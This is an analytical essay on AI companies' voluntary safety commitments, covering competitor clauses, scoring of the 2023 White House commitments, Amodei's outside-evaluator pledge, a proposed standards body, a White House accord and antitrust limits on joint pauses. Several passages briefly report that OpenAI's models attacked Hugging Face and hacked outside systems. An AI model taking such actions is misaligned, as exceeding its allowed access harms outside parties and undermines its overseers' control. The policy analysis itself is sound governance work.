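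Some penalties would harm the public as well as the offender. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways for labs to work together, including sharing safety incidents, near-misses and methods of keeping models under control. Excluding an offender from such an arrangement would punish it, but would also leave its models more dangerous. Customers and governments could withhold contracts instead.

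Dario Amodei emphasises rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it could reduce the temptation to breach, at least for practices that recruits can see and care about. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and the effect may be slow, given that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

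### A clause with a floor and an end date

Companies could also rewrite their competitor clauses so that one breach justifies as little as possible. A narrow clause would apply only after an independent body confirmed that a named rival had gained an advantage by breaking a comparable commitment. The company could then relax only the corresponding safeguard, and never below a fixed floor. It would have to publish its evidence and the intended change before acting. The permission would expire after, say, 90 days unless the company showed that the reasons still applied.

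The floor limits the damage if everyone uses the clause at once. Advance notice gives employees, researchers and regulators a chance to object while the safeguard is still in place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly requires a state that wants to leave to give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. With an expiry date, the safeguard returns unless the company can show that suspending it is still justified.

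A company might forever renew a clause that lets it relax a safety promise when a rival does, especially if the rival has published a model's weights and can't recall them. But it would have to check each time whether attackers really use that model and whether other defences have improved. A stronger objection is that any exception makes the promise less believable. For filters against weapons capable of mass killing, it would be safer to have no such clause, because keeping the filters burdens a company far less than a long pause and protects people who have no part in the competition. An exception is easier to defend for a promise to pause, because a company that pauses alone could lose its position.

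### What became of the 2023 promises

None of these designs works if outsiders can't tell who has kept a promise. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether they had kept them.

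They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. The promise to prioritise research on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total.

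OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and companies that signed earlier also tended to do better.

The scores are better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the sixteen barely develop models, so promises about model weights don't fit them well. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

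That is still a serious problem for a norm, because a company looking for an excuse could point to the eleven zeros, and the companies that scored them could not easily refute the accusation with public evidence. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend precise promises that are tailored to each company's work and backed by evidence the public can check. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing. This would help people detect breaches, but it would deter them only if somebody acted on the report.

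The Forum members' higher scores fit Ostrom's view that people comply more when they deal with one another regularly and can see what others do. But the members are also large companies that have the staff to write reports and attract more scrutiny, and we can't tell from the scores which of these factors explain the difference.

### What the September statements bound companies to do

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, made one immediate promise, that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. Anthropic would still be bound by its promise if a rival refused or obstructed evaluators.

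The other two steps in his plan depend on cooperation. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Amodei also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Unusually, he treated a rival's accident as a reason to do more, whereas a competitor clause can make a rival's weak safeguards a reason to do less.

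The other leaders committed themselves to different degrees. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Neither reply contained a specific promise. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and soon matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. According to ABC News, he also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

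That partly answered David Sacks's dare to slow down without the government. Evaluators can show whether a company is slowing down, but a company can let them in without slowing down. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei had also proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and limit how fast AI improves itself. He described Anthropic's own actions under this plan as first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". He still called halting AI development infeasible and undesirable.

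Critics doubted that embedded evaluators would have enough power. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. In his longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Evaluators would still make breaches easier to detect, and publicity can hurt a company. But unless companies are penalized for breaches, evaluators do little to reduce the temptation to commit them.

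### The proposed standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already been discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July. He wanted the body to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That organisation can fine, suspend or expel a firm, a range of sanctions much like the ones Ostrom found. Because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, a broker can't escape the rules by resigning, and one broker's fraud doesn't free the others from them.

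A purely voluntary AI body would lack that power. A member could quit when the body tried to punish it, and the remaining members could then complain that they were following rules their competitor had escaped. In September the companies were still only discussing the idea.

Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, including models from "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate them, so an independent body would have to confirm any serious accusation.

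Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted common measurement standards, a way to report failed tests, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what testers find. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators.

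### The White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
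- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions possible future laws, but the signatories made their commitments regardless. It created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

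A company's own controls might not be enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

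The signatories promised outside audits but left common standards for them to later meetings. Until those standards exist, passing an audit at one company may mean less than passing one at another.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells audits, so she may gain if the government requires accredited auditors. The question is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A standards body could reduce the problem by assigning auditors and publishing the results in a common format.

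The accord's reported terms don't release the signatories if one of them breaks it, but they don't include a penalty either, so a company that left would lose little except its reputation. Microsoft and Amazon, whose own policies take rivals' models into account, are not among the six signatories.

| Attempt | What companies promised | What happened next | Would a rival's breach release the others? |
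|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge, 12 September | Outside evaluators with access like employees' | Anthropic began working with them by November | No, the promise is unilateral |
| OpenAI's pledge, days later | The same | OpenAI backed a bill to make evaluators compulsory | No condition reported |
| Replies by Musk and Hassabis | Nothing specific | Musk proposed that rivals test one another; xAI and Google signed the accord | They promised nothing that a breach could release |
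| Proposed standards body | Nothing yet | Discussions in September | Undecided |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, checks, outside auditors and board oversight | Amodei called for legislation in November | No exception reported, but no penalty either |

### Agreements between competitors

A stronger pact might break the law. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against turning this conditional offer into a contract.

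Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits those that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, and companies that jointly pause are agreeing not to make or sell new products. Even if a court weighs benefits against harms, it may not accept safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Act.

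Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses if its model fails a safety test, and others pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, and greatest if the companies sign a formal pact. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

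Commitments, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also help an antitrust prosecutor prove that competitors had made an agreement. Companies that agree not to deal with an offender may be running an illegal boycott, so it would be safer for an independent body or a government to decide on penalties. White House support doesn't remove the antitrust risk, because state attorneys general and private parties can sue too, and private parties can win three times their losses.

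Without an exemption, each company can still keep its own safeguards, invite evaluators and publish the results. Companies may also lobby together for a law. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, since a company that stops development because the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. Such a law could also set a minimum that no company can lower, so that a rival's breach becomes a matter for the regulator instead of an excuse to relax safeguards. It would also reduce the temptation to breach if the penalties exceeded the likely gain. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

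Clearer guidance on collaboration between competitors might help sooner. American authorities withdrew their guidelines in 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into the subject in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, replied that collaboration can help competition and that the test should be whether it harms consumers, for example by restricting output. Joint safety research might pass that test, but an agreement to pause wouldn't obviously pass it.

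There are good reasons to keep any exemption from competition law narrow. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could also protect their profits or keep out smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead, who takes the safety case more seriously, also opposes a general exemption. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption, which makes it harder for the company to blame competition law if it weakens its safeguards.

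### Developers outside the agreement

Developers in China haven't signed the accord, so they can't breach it. If their conduct released the signatories, the accord would hardly bind anyone, since some outsider will always be doing less. So an agreement should specify which outside events matter. For example, it could let companies reconsider the pace of development once an independent body confirms that an outside developer has reached a stated capability, but not let them weaken their filters against biological weapons.

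Competition from China matters most to the pace of development. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far companies can slow down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to three-quarters of their former speed, while Chinese companies keep going at that former speed. The Americans lose three months of their lead each year, so it is gone after two years. By then, slowing down has delayed their progress by only six months. Amodei hoped it might gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Unless the American lead is at least that long, he needs China's cooperation to gain that time.

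He ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. It would also be the hardest to verify, because a government can count missiles more easily than it can see what happens inside a data centre.

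The easier agreements could start before anyone has solved that problem. Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline would let one country ask what had happened before concluding that the other had broken a promise, though it wouldn't stop either from breaking one.
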